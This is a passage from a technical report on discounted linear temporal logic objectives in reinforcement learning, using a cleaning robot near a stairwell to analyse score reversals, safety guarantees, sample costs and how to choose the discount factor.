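| Ordinary LTL | 0 | 1 |

A robot that maximises the discounted score takes the shortcut. The fall doesn't lower the shortcut's score, because that score is the smaller of two, and the smaller one here is for reaching the charger. The shortcut would still score 0.904 if the robot fell at any step from 234 onwards, or never fell. The safe route scores higher only if the fall comes by step 133. GLTL multiplies the two scores instead, so the fall lowers the shortcut's score, but only to 0.898.

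The preference reverses in favor of the safe route once λ^30 exceeds 1 − λ^500, near λ = 0.9958 (near 0.9952 in GLTL). At λ = 0.999, the shortcut scores 0.39 and the safe route scores 0.97. But the λ at which the preference reverses depends on when the fall happens.

| Step of the fall | Safe route wins for λ above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9881 |
| 500 | 0.9958 |
| 5,000 | 0.99924 |
| 50,000 | 0.99989 |

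An engineer who doesn't know about the tilting floor can't tell which row applies.

### A certain failure against a small risk

"Always safe" produces the same kind of reversal on its own, without the conjunction. Suppose one policy is certain to enter the stairwell at step 300, while another enters it immediately with probability 0.05 and otherwise never does. The first scores 1 − 0.99^300 = 0.951 and the second scores 0.95. The first policy therefore scores slightly higher, even though its probability of satisfying the requirement is 0 and the second's is 0.95.

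In general, a certain failure at step n beats an immediate failure of probability q whenever λ^n is below q.

| Probability of immediate failure | Certain failure scores higher from step |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 299 |
| 0.01 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 688 |
| 10^−6 | 1,375 |

These are the effective horizons with q in place of ε. In the last row, a robot that takes one step per second would choose a certain fall after 23 minutes over a one-in-a-million chance of falling now.

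Whether that is a mistake depends on how long the robot runs. If it stops after 200 steps, the policy that fails at step 300 is the better one, because it never fails while the robot is in use. If the robot runs all day, choosing that policy is a serious mistake, because the robot will reach the failure.

Both reversals disappear when λ is close enough to 1, whereas the wrong choice in Voloshin and colleagues' charging-room example persists. In the reversals, the score measures the right property but discounts late violations too heavily.

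### What a score certifies

Let τ be the step of the first violation, and count λ^τ as 0 if there is none. The score of "always safe" is then V = 1 − E[λ^τ]. A run that stays safe forever scores 1 and every other run scores at least 0, so

V ≥ P(no violation ever).

A low score is therefore informative. If a policy scores 0.8, its probability of permanent safety is at most 0.8. A high score proves nothing of the kind, since a robot on the sloping side of the corridor can score 0.9999 and is still certain to fall. (The inequality holds for "always" alone. Once the formula includes a goal, a perfect run can score less than 1, as the safe route does.)

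A high score does limit early violations. Suppose V is at least 1 − ε, so that E[λ^τ] is at most ε. Every run with a violation by step T contributes at least λ^T to this average, weighted by its probability. Hence

λ^T · P(violation by step T) ≤ ε, or P(violation by step T) ≤ ε/λ^T.

The bound grows exponentially with T, and it becomes empty when it reaches 1, at the effective horizon.

| Step T | Score at least 0.99 | Score at least 0.999 | Score at least 0.9999 |
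|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.0027 | 0.00027 |
| 300 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| 500 | no limit | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 700 | no limit | no limit | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

At λ = 0.99, the limit doubles every 69 steps, and cutting ε by a factor of ten extends the certified period by only 229 steps. No argument can improve the bound, because some policies meet it exactly. For example, a policy that enters the stairwell with probability 0.204 at step 300, and never at any other step, scores 0.99.

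Inequalities similar to both of these appear in work on safe reinforcement learning. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) sum the probability of being in the safe set at each step t, weighted by λ^t. They note that a high discounted sum is necessary for permanent safety but not sufficient. If the sum falls short of its maximum by at most λ^T · δ, they prove that the agent stays safe through step T with probability at least 1 − δ. To guarantee that some policy meets this strict condition, they assume there is a policy whose probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most λ^T(1 − λ)δ. For 95% safety over 500 steps at λ = 0.99, that bound is about three in a million.

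Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set a budget for the discounted number of unsafe steps over a fixed number of steps and derive a limit on the probability of any violation. Without discounting, a budget of 1% keeps that probability below 1%. With a discount factor of λ = 0.99, their formula gives a limit of 1.7% for 100 steps and 30% for 500. They still preferred a factor below 1 because it gave better results in their experiments. A smaller budget restores the original limit but makes the policy more cautious.

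Only a score of exactly 1 certifies permanent safety. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses the equivalent fact that, if unsafe states carry a positive cost, a discounted cost of zero means the agent almost surely never enters one. Any positive threshold permits some violations, and the paper criticizes such thresholds for mixing up the requirement with a tuning parameter. With a known model, an engineer could first discard every policy whose safety score is below 1 and then choose the fastest of the rest. This would exclude the shortcut at every λ above 0.

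So discounting alone preserves the difference between "never" and "late", but the tolerance ε that any learner needs erases it. Something similar happens with goals. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a discounted value for arriving safely at a base set and proves that it is positive in exactly the same cases as the undiscounted value. But at λ = 0.99, an arrival after 1,000 steps has a discounted value of 0.00004, which a learner with an error of 0.01 can't distinguish from zero.

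### Should late violations count for less?

The usual defence of discounting is that distant faults matter less, but *Discounting the future in systems theory* made this argument about a "potential bug". The argument depends largely on the bug being only potential, since engineers may find and fix it before it does any harm, whereas the fall at the end of the shortcut is certain.

A second defence is that a robot can replan as it goes, and a violation weighs more as it gets closer. The fall at step 500 lowers the safety score by 0.007 when evaluated from step 0, by 0.37 from step 400, and by 0.90 from step 490. On this view, the robot ignores the danger only while it is far off.

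This works if the robot can still avoid the danger when it starts to matter. Suppose a worn wheel will send the robot down the stairs at step 500 unless it stops for a repair, and the penalty for stopping is a tenth of the penalty for an immediate fall. Stopping is worthwhile once the fall is at most 229 steps away, because 0.99^229 is just above 0.1. If repairs are available at any time up to step 400, the robot gets one. If the only workshop on its route is at step 200, the fall is still 300 steps away and has a weight of 0.049, so the robot drives past and can no longer get a repair when the fall outweighs it.

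Replanning makes no difference in either case. Exponential discounting shrinks everything after a given step by the same factor, so the robot weighs the repair against the fall the same way at step 0 as it will when it reaches the workshop. In the shortcut case, the robot's last chance to avoid the fall comes at the start. At step 490 its safety score is down to 0.10, but every action leads to the same fall, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

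*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls such positions irrecoverable states, meaning states that aren't yet unsafe but from which every sequence of actions leads to an unsafe state. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car one metre from the curb at 80 km/h. The car hits the curb in about 0.05 seconds, which is about five steps for a controller that acts 100 times a second. At λ = 0.99, the collision keeps 95% of its weight. Discounting does little harm here because the crash comes so soon after the state becomes irrecoverable.

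The 2022 paper assumes that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps, so a planner that looks at least that far ahead can avoid those states. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) makes a similar assumption because, without it, safe control in general requires perfect knowledge of the system over arbitrarily long horizons. The assumption is reasonable for machines that respond quickly to their controls. For the tilting floor, it holds only with a horizon of about 500 steps.

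A short lookahead fails even without discounting. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies switches that let an untrusted controller act until safety is at stake, then hand control to a safe one. In its three-state example, the switch allows a move because the next state is safe, but the system must then enter the unsafe state one step later. Adding states in between delays the violation, so any fixed lookahead will miss it if the path is long enough.

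The defence is much stronger when something outside the model may remove the danger. If there is a 1% chance at each step that a technician levels the floor, the probability that it is still tilting at step 500 is 0.99^500, or 0.7%. The shortcut's safety score of 0.993 then equals the robot's chance of never falling. The same calculation applies if there is a 1% chance at each step that the owner replaces the robot. Web servers come closer to these conditions than most robots, since their operators patch them often and a failed request usually does no lasting damage.

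If repair or replacement is unlikely, giving late violations less weight means judging that the harm itself matters less, which is hard to accept for injuries. At one step per second, the robot on the shortcut falls about eight minutes after it sets off, and the delay does not reduce the harm to a person standing at the foot of the stairs.

### "Every request is answered"

The requirement G(request → F response), which Almagor and colleagues use to motivate discounting, covers an endless series of obligations rather than a single catastrophe. Suppose a request arrives at every step, and G and F both have λ = 0.99. One server answers every request one step late, forever. The delay lowers the score most at step 0, by 0.01, so this server scores 0.99. Another server answers instantly through step 499 and then shuts down permanently. It first ignores a request at step 500, so it gets a higher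 score of 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993.

The server that stops working scores higher, although it leaves infinitely many requests unanswered. Any shutdown at step 459 or later gives the same ranking. The score depends only on when the first ignored request arrives.

Replanning helps in this case. After one late answer at step 0, the original score can't exceed 0.99, so under that score the server has no reason to keep working after step 458. A server that rescores its plans from the current step gives the current request full weight and keeps answering. Replanning fails only if an earlier decision has made answering impossible, for example by deleting the data that the answers require.

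With an undiscounted G, the slow server scores 0.99 and the one that shuts down scores 0, but the requirement is no longer learnable. Giving G a discount factor much closer to 1 is a compromise that keeps it learnable. With 0.9999 for G and 0.99 for F, the slow server still scores 0.99, and the score of the one that shuts down drops to 0.05. A server that shuts down now has to last until step 46,050 to outscore the slow one. However, the horizon is a hundred times longer, and there may no longer be a finite reward machine.

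### Searching with a discount, checking without one

An engineer can also use the discounted score only to find a policy, and then calculate that policy's undiscounted probability of staying safe. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, do this for partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent receives observations that may not reveal the current state. No algorithm can decide in general whether a POMDP has a policy that stays safe forever with more than a given probability. Their method, CPLUS, takes advantage of the fact that checking a given finite-memory policy takes only polynomial time.

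1. A planner called DESPOT simulates possible futures and recommends an action for a given history. It maximises a discounted reward of −1 for entering a bad state, with λ = 0.95. Adding 1 to this reward gives the discounted score of "always safe".
2. A learning algorithm generalises from the recommendations to a controller with finitely many internal states.
3. The model checker Storm computes the controller's undiscounted probability of never entering a bad state. If this exceeds the required threshold, the method returns the controller.
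4. Otherwise Storm supplies a set of failing paths. CPLUS searches them for a step where the controller departs from DESPOT's advice, and uses it to correct the controller. If it finds none, it gives up.

In the paper's small example, a robot on a 4 × 3 grid sees only the colour of its cell, and each move fails with probability 0.1, which leaves it in place. The robot must stay safe forever with probability above 0.7. The first controller always moves right and leaves the grid within four moves with probability 0.66, so Storm rejects it. The second moves right three times and then moves back and forth between two safe cells. It stays safe with probability 0.729 and passes.

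Larger tests had mixed results. Chakraborty and colleagues generated five random grids of each size from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20, with a tenth of the cells bad. For a threshold of 0.2, CPLUS found a verified controller for all 20 grids. For 0.5 it solved all five of the smallest grids, then two, one and none as the size increased. PAYNT, a tool that tries out controllers in order of size, solved 19 of the 20 at that threshold, so suitable controllers existed and the search had missed them. CPLUS did better where the controller needs a lot of memory. In a corridor where the robot has to move right 50 times and then down, it found a controller with 53 internal states in 139 seconds, while PAYNT ran out of time after 600. (For that task, the method replaced "eventually" with a deadline of 100 steps.)

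It is unclear how much the discount contributed to the failures. At λ = 0.95, the effective horizon for ε = 0.01 is only 90 steps. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quantify the resulting error and that tasks with longer horizons may be affected more. For any policy, the error approaches zero as λ approaches 1, but no single λ below 1 is accurate for all policies.

The final check would catch the reversals described above but wouldn't necessarily correct them. For example, a planner with λ = 0.95 chooses certain failure at step 300 over a 5% risk of immediate failure, even when the required safety probability is 0.9. Storm computes a safety probability of 0 and returns the failing path, but the controller already follows the planner's advice at every step of that path. CPLUS therefore finds nothing to correct and stops, although the other policy would have passed. For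 this reason, the method's completeness theorem assumes that the planner's own policy is good enough. An engineer could raise λ and search again, and in this example any value above 0.9901 would make the planner choose the policy that passes.

Another approach builds the undiscounted requirement into the search. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) does this for all of LTL in POMDPs. Its method first computes sets of states for which a single policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 from every state in the set. The planner's reward is then the probability that the system is in such a set, so the expected reward never exceeds the true satisfaction probability. In the paper's introductory example, this method certified a probability of 0.8, while an older reward scheme that does not account for the agent's limited observations predicted 1 and achieved 0.

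The method ran on models with over 40,000 states in a few minutes, but the policies got worse as the grids grew. For the task of returning to a goal forever while avoiding traps, the satisfaction probability was 0.53 on a 50 × 50 grid and 0.06 on a 120 × 120 grid. On the smaller grid, the probability for reaching the goal just once was 0.33, although that task can't be harder. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the larger automaton for the second formula, which requires a deeper search.

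These checks require knowledge that a learning agent usually lacks. Storm needs the full model, including its transition probabilities. Estimated probabilities are a poor substitute, because a check that uses them can't detect a hazard that never occurred in the learner's data. The sets of Zhou and colleagues depend only on which transitions are possible, but a learner may not know that either. Zhou and colleagues leave the case of an unknown model to future work.

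Without a model, an engineer can test the learned policy and count violations without discounting them. If about 3,000 independent runs of 500 steps had no violations, the engineer could be 95% confident that the chance of a violation within 500 steps is below about 0.1%, but the runs wouldn't test anything later. On the shortcut, the fall would never appear in 400-step runs, however many the engineer did, but it would appear in a single run that continued past step 500.

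## Choosing the discount factor: a system with a known service life

An engineer who knows roughly how long a machine will run has a basis for choosing λ. The calculation below is this report's own. The cleaning robot has a service life of 10,000 steps. It has to learn a policy for G ¬stairwell, and its owner accepts a 1% chance of a fall during those 10,000 steps.

### The hazard a learner may ignore

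In the two-action corridor, the safe side scores 1. The sloping side, with hazard h per pass, has de Alfaro's discounted safety value,

(1 − λ) / (1 − λ + λh).

(Littman and colleagues write the denominator as 1 − λ + h, which is almost the same when λ is close to 1.) Keeping to the sloping side is therefore ε-optimal whenever the shortfall λh/(1 − λ + λh) is at most ε, which means

h ≤ ε(1 − λ) / (λ(1 − ε)).

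For λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.0001, or one fall in 9,800 passes. The robot makes 10,000 passes during its service life, so at this limit it falls at least once with probability 64%, and a learner that returns this policy still satisfies its guarantee.

The next table keeps ε at 0.01.

| λ | Largest hazard that is still ε-optimal | Chance of a fall within 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
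| 0.9 | 0.0011 | over 99.99% |
| 0.99 | 0.00010 | 64% |
| 0.999 | 0.000010 | 9.6% |
| 0.9999 | 0.0000010 | 1.0% |
| 0.99999 | 0.00000010 | 0.10% |

When the risk is small, it is close to ε · N · (1 − λ), where N is the service life. So if 1/(1 − λ) equals the service life, ε is roughly the lifetime risk. To work backwards from an accepted risk r, set h to r/N and solve for λ:

λ = ε / (ε + h(1 − ε)).

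With r = 1% and ε = 0.01, this gives λ = 0.9999.

### Falls that come late

A constant hazard is a fairly mild case. Parts wear out, so a policy's risk may be concentrated near the end of the service life, and such a policy loses less of its score than one whose risk is spread evenly. The bound from the previous section holds for every pattern of risk. If a hazard-free policy exists, the probability that an ε-optimal policy leads to a fall within N steps is at most ε/λ^N. For λ = 0.9999, ε = 0.01 and N = 10,000, the bound is 2.7%, compared with 1% without discounting.

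What matters, then, is how much weight a fall in the last step still has. For it to keep half its weight,

λ = 0.5^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.99993,

and for any other weight w the answer is w^(1/N). To guarantee a lifetime risk of at most r, the designer also needs ε ≤ r · λ^N, which is 0.005 here. Other pairs would do as well, such as a lower λ with a smaller ε or a higher λ with a larger one. The choice between them depends on what they cost.

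### What the samples cost

The standard sample bounds assume a generative model, meaning a simulator that can try any action in any state. (For a robot beside a stairwell this is the sensible assumption, since the samples will include falls.) For rewards between 0 and 1, Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, showed that estimating the best achievable values takes a number of samples proportional to 1/(1 − λ)³. Sidford, Wang and Wu (2018), in *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process*, obtained the same cube for finding a policy, up to logarithmic factors. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, removed the extra logarithms. They proved that the counting method that Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues analysed needs on the order of

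|S||A| · log(|S||A|/δ) / ((1 − λ)³ ε²)

samples, and that no method which fixes its sampling plan in advance can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

A discounted LTL score is the total multiplied by 1 − λ. An error of ε in the score is therefore an error of ε/(1 − λ) in the total. Substituting this cancels two of the three factors and leaves

|S||A| · log(|S||A|/δ) / ((1 − λ) ε²).

On the scale from 0 to 1, making the horizon ten times longer requires ten times as many samples, and halving the error requires four times as many. The table applies this to the robot, with ε in each row just small enough to guarantee a lifetime risk of 1%.

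| λ | Weight of a fall at step 10,000 | ε needed | 1/((1 − λ)ε²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 × 10^−44 | 2 × 10^−46 | about 10^93 |
| 0.999 | 0.000045 | 0.00000045 | 5 × 10^15 |
| 0.9999 | 0.37 | 0.0037 | 740 million |
| 0.99993 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 580 million |
| 0.99995 | 0.61 | 0.0061 | 540 million |
| 0.99999 | 0.90 | 0.0090 | 1.2 billion |
| 0.999999 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 10 billion |

For comparison, the careless choice of λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 gives a factor of 1 million in the last column, so the requirement for the guarantee is about 540 times as large.

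The factor in the last column is smallest when λ maximises (1 − λ) · λ^(2N), which gives λ = 2N/(2N + 1), or very nearly 1 − 1/(2N). The matching error is then ε ≈ 0.61r, the factor is about 5.4 · N/r², and the effective time scale 1/(1 − λ) is about twice the service life.

### Why no choice removes the trade-off

As λ falls below the value that requires the fewest samples, the weight of the last step shrinks exponentially, and ε has to shrink with it. Raising λ above that value helps little because no weight can exceed 1. Going from 0.99995 towards 1 allows ε to grow by a factor of at most 1.65, while 1/(1 − λ) grows without limit. Even at the best λ, the number of samples is proportional to the service life, and a risk ten times lower requires a hundred times as many.

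A learner would need some of these samples even without discounting. Suppose the hazard on the sloping side is just above two in a million. Then no policy keeps the lifetime risk below 1% in both versions of the corridor, even one that divides its passes equally between the two sides. The argument from the mirrored buildings therefore applies, and for δ = 0.05 any learner needs at least 1.1 million samples, whatever the value of λ.

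The gap between 1.1 million and 540 million is partly due to the general bound having to cover cases where every action has some hazard. If one action has no hazard, about 3 million clean trials are enough to make a hazard above one in a million implausible. Otherwise, the learner has to compare two rates, and telling a hazard h from h + d takes on the order of h/d² trials, which is 100 million for h = 10^−4 and d = 10^−6.

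The bounds are also a poor guide to the actual number of samples needed. Zurek and Chen give explicit constants, and for a robot with 100 states, five actions and δ = 0.05, their results put the worst-case requirement at λ = 0.99995 between 28 million and 4.5 × 10^15 samples. A designer can use the formula to compare two values of λ, but it is little help in deciding how many samples to collect.

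According to *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), finding a meaningful policy takes at least about |S||A|/(1 − λ) samples, or roughly 20,000 per state-action pair at λ = 0.99995. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that methods which estimate a model can reach the optimal rate, while standard versions of Q-learning fall short of it in some regimes.

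### When the time step changes

A discount factor is meaningful only relative to the length of a step. Suppose the robot takes one step per second, and an engineer replaces its controller with one that acts ten times a second. The service life is now 100,000 steps. With λ still at 0.99995, a fall at the end of the service life has a weight of 0.0067 instead of 0.61, so the same formula no longer provides the guarantee.

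The correction is to raise λ to the power of the new step length, measured in old steps:

λ_new = 0.99995^0.1 = 0.999995.

*Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) applies this correction in all its comparisons, even to the baseline that gets no other adjustment, because it would otherwise be unfairly short-sighted. The paper also multiplies rewards by the step length. In discounted LTL the reward machine already does this scaling, since its reward of 1 − λ per step shrinks almost exactly tenfold. The accepted error ε stays the same because the score still runs from 0 to 1. The number of samples rises tenfold, but each covers a tenth of the time, so the robot needs about as many hours of simulated experience as before.

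The "next" operator X used to look one second ahead and now looks a tenth of a second ahead. To keep the old meaning of X corridor, the engineer has to write ten X's in a row. Their ten new discount factors multiply to the old one, so the score is still correct.

### One factor for safety and another for promptness

A λ chosen for 10,000 steps of safety gives the robot little incentive to hurry. If F charger has the same factor of 0.99995, arriving 120 steps late lowers the robot's score by only 0.006, which is within the learner's allowed error. The obvious remedy is to give the two operators different factors, say 0.99995 for G ¬stairwell and 0.99 for F charger. With these factors, the shortcut with the tilting floor no longer ranks above the safe route, scoring 0.02 against 0.74.

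But the two factors also set an exchange rate between speed and safety. Write λ_F for the factor on F charger. A clean run that reaches the charger at step n scores λ_F^n, provided the safety half isn't the smaller one, and a run with an early fall scores almost 0. Saving one step is then worth an additional risk q of an early fall if (1 − q) · λ_F^(n−1) is above λ_F^n, or in other words if

q < 1 − λ_F.

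With λ_F = 0.99, the robot would accept almost a 1% risk of falling, the owner's entire risk allowance for the service life, to arrive one step earlier. With λ_F = 0.9999, it would accept a 0.01% risk for each step saved.

Using a second factor also makes the computation harder. The reward-machine construction requires a single factor, and with several factors an exactly optimal policy may need unlimited memory. The general learning algorithm of Alur and colleagues still works, but its horizon depends on the larger factor. For λ_max = 0.99995 and ε = 0.006, it has to unroll the MDP for about 102,000 steps, ten times the service life.

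It seems better to keep the two scores separate. The designer can treat the safety score as a constraint, much as Mestres and colleagues limit unsafe steps, and maximise promptness among the policies that satisfy it. Each score then has its own two-state reward machine, and the choice of λ_F does not implicitly set a trade-off between safety and promptness.

### Weights that fade more slowly

Exponential weights are a choice, and Almagor and colleagues allow any function that decreases to 0. Their example 1/(i + 1) falls to 0.0001 at step 10,000, which is far too low here, but one can stretch it. The weight

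η(i) = 1 / (1 + i/10,000)

is 1/2 at step 10,000, like 0.99993^i. At step 100,000 it is still 0.09, while the exponential weight has dropped to 0.001. If nobody is sure that the robot will really retire on time, this longer tail is attractive.

"Always safe" remains learnable with such weights. If two runs agree for n steps, their scores differ by at most η(n), which goes to 0 as n grows, so the score is uniformly continuous and the theorem of Yang and colleagues applies. The horizon is longer, though, at 990,000 steps for ε = 0.01, compared with about 66,000 for the exponential weight.

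The more serious problem is that plans can change as time passes. Suppose the robot reaches a workshop at step 1,000. A repair there carries a 10% risk of falling at the next step, but without one the robot is certain to fall at step 1,200. The table shows the expected loss of score under the plain weight 1/(i + 1).

| Evaluated from | With the repair | Without the repair | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
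| step 0 | 0.1 × 1/1,002 = 0.0001 | 1/1,201 = 0.0008 | repair |
| step 1,000 | 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 | 1/201 = 0.005 | no repair |

At step 0 the robot plans to have the repair, but when it reaches the workshop it drives on. With exponential weights this reversal can't happen, as the example of the worn wheel showed. At λ = 0.99 the later fall always has 0.135 times the weight of the earlier one, so the robot prefers the repair both at step 0 and at the workshop.

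If the agent applies the same weights afresh at every step, only exponential weights have this property. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) credits the result to Strotz, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) states it as a proposition. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports a simulation of the inconsistency that other weights can cause. An agent with hyperbolic weights (the family that includes 1/(i + 1)) could take a small reward at once or work towards a larger one. At one parameter setting, it planned at every step to start on the larger reward a little later, and it never did. At the other settings tested, it behaved consistently.

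*Time Consistent Discounting* also considers weights that depend on the agent's age, which offer a way out. If the robot counts its steps and keeps using the weights as seen from step 0, it sticks to its plan and has the repair. The paper also shows that nearly consistent weights cause little regret. But a robot that counts its steps loses the main convenience of exponential discounting, which is that the best action for "always safe" depends only on the current state.

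### Raising λ during training

Large discount factors make learning algorithms slower and less stable, so many practitioners begin with a small one and increase it. The most developed version of this comes from control theory, where the aim is to compute from which states a system can stay safe. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, describes the standard equation, due to Fisac and colleagues:

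V(x) = (1 − λ) · ℓ(x) + λ · max{ ℓ(x), V(next state) },

where ℓ(x) measures how unsafe state x is. As in de Alfaro's equations, the discount makes the solution unique, and the solution approaches the undiscounted value as training moves λ towards 1. If ℓ is simply 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, V is λ^n for a system that first becomes unsafe after n steps. This is 1 minus the discounted LTL score.

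*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies tasks in which a system must reach a target without entering a forbidden region. It proves that the set of states classified as successful grows with λ, never includes an unsuccessful state, and approaches the true set as λ approaches 1. In its experiments, deep networks approximated the true values as long as λ increased slowly. The estimate is cautious because discounting reduces the weight of late successes. In an "always safe" requirement such as G ¬stairwell, discounting reduces the weight of late failures instead, so a designer shouldn't expect the estimate to be cautious there.

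The drawback is that the usual procedure solves a series of equations, one for each λ, as *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) notes. That paper proposes a value function with a fixed discount that makes the series unnecessary. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also tries to correct for the discount instead of removing it. Its discounted value gives a lower bound on the probability of success, but the bound becomes very weak on long tasks. At λ = 0.99, a policy that always succeeds after 300 steps would keep only 5% of its value. To undo this, the paper divides by a compensation factor computed over successful runs.

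Advice on when to stop raising λ is rough. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) suggests increasing it until training becomes unstable. If the relevant behaviour should appear within H steps, it recommends keeping λ^H above about 0.05. For H = 10,000, this allows λ = 0.9997. That may be enough for reaching a goal, but by the formula above, a 1% guarantee on falls requires about 25 times as many samples at that λ as at 0.99995. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which trains networks to tune an optimisation algorithm, found that larger discount factors helped with long horizons but made learning less stable. By one of its measures, the default of 0.99 with an adjusted reward did best.

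One schedule for λ has a proven guarantee. For long-run average rewards, Zurek and Chen show that letting 1/(1 − λ) grow with the square root of the number of samples is optimal up to a constant factor. Their theorem assumes, roughly, that the system can always return to the states that matter. A robot at the bottom of the stairs can't return to them, so the result doesn't apply to irreversible violations.

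A schedule helps an algorithm make better use of its data, but the final λ still determines how many samples the guarantee needs.

### A plain horizon of 10,000 steps

With a known service life, the designer could drop discounting and maximise the probability of no fall in the first 10,000 steps. This objective is learnable because its horizon is finite. Its advantage is that the score is exactly the quantity the owner cares about, and ε can equal the full 1%. Discounting at λ = 0.99995 distorts the comparison slightly, because a 1.5% chance of a fall at the very end scores better than a 1% chance at the start.

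Using a finite horizon instead of discounting would probably reduce the number of samples only modestly. In the formula above, discounting requires about 5.4 times as many samples as N/r², and a finite horizon might avoid much of that increase. The sample bound in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* doesn't establish how much, because it covers finite-horizon problems in which the transition probabilities can differ at every time step, while those of a stairwell stay the same.

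Since the best action can depend on the step number, the table of actions for 100 states can have a million entries. The robot also has to track how many steps remain before a fixed date. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) notes that a fixed lifetime gives consistent plans, whereas a window that always extends the same distance ahead does not. The finite-horizon policy ignores any fall after step 10,000, which matters a great deal if the owner keeps the robot for another month. The discounted policy is the same at every step and applies just as well after the robot's planned retirement.

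The two approaches can also be combined. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trains on a bounded horizon that grows during training, so its equations converge without a discount factor. It still offers discounting as an option for tasks with a goal, to encourage the system to reach the goal sooner.

For the robot, the choice between a finite horizon and discounting depends mostly on how firm the retirement date is. If the date is fixed, the finite horizon is the more accurate objective. If the owner might instead replace the robot with the same small probability at each step, the discounted score with the matching λ is exactly the probability that the robot doesn't fall before it is replaced.

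### A procedure

1. Fix the length of a time step and express the service life as a number of steps, N. If the date of retirement is uncertain, use a late estimate.
2. Ask the owner for the largest acceptable probability r of a violation during the whole service life. A figure per step is easy to misjudge, as the 64% showed.
3. Set λ = 1 − 1/(2N) and ε = 0.6r. For N = 10,000 and r = 1%, these are 0.99995 and 0.006.
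4. If nobody can say whether a hazard-free policy exists, halve ε, which quadruples the samples. The theorem of Zurek and Chen also bounds the error in the estimated best score, so after training the lifetime risk is at most (1 − estimated best score + 2ε)/λ^N. If this exceeds r, the environment may not contain a policy that is safe enough.
5. Compare the cost, |S||A|/((1 − λ)ε²) up to logarithms and a constant, with what the simulator can deliver. If it is too high, the options are to accept a larger r, remove actions that are known to be dangerous, or supply a lower bound on the transition probabilities. Lowering λ only hides the problem.
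6. Train with a smaller λ first if that helps, but finish at the value from step 3. Keep promptness in a separate score.
7. Test the finished policy in the simulator, without discounting, for the full service life. If 299 runs of 10,000 steps contain no violation, the lifetime risk is below 1% with 95% confidence. This takes about 3 million steps.

The designer needs to know the service life, the step length, the accepted risk, the tolerated failure probability δ and the numbers of states and actions. None of these is a transition probability, so the designer can know them all before taking the first sample. The procedure also needs a simulator that contains the real hazards. If the simulator omits the slope in the corridor floor, neither the training nor the final test will reveal it at any value of λ.
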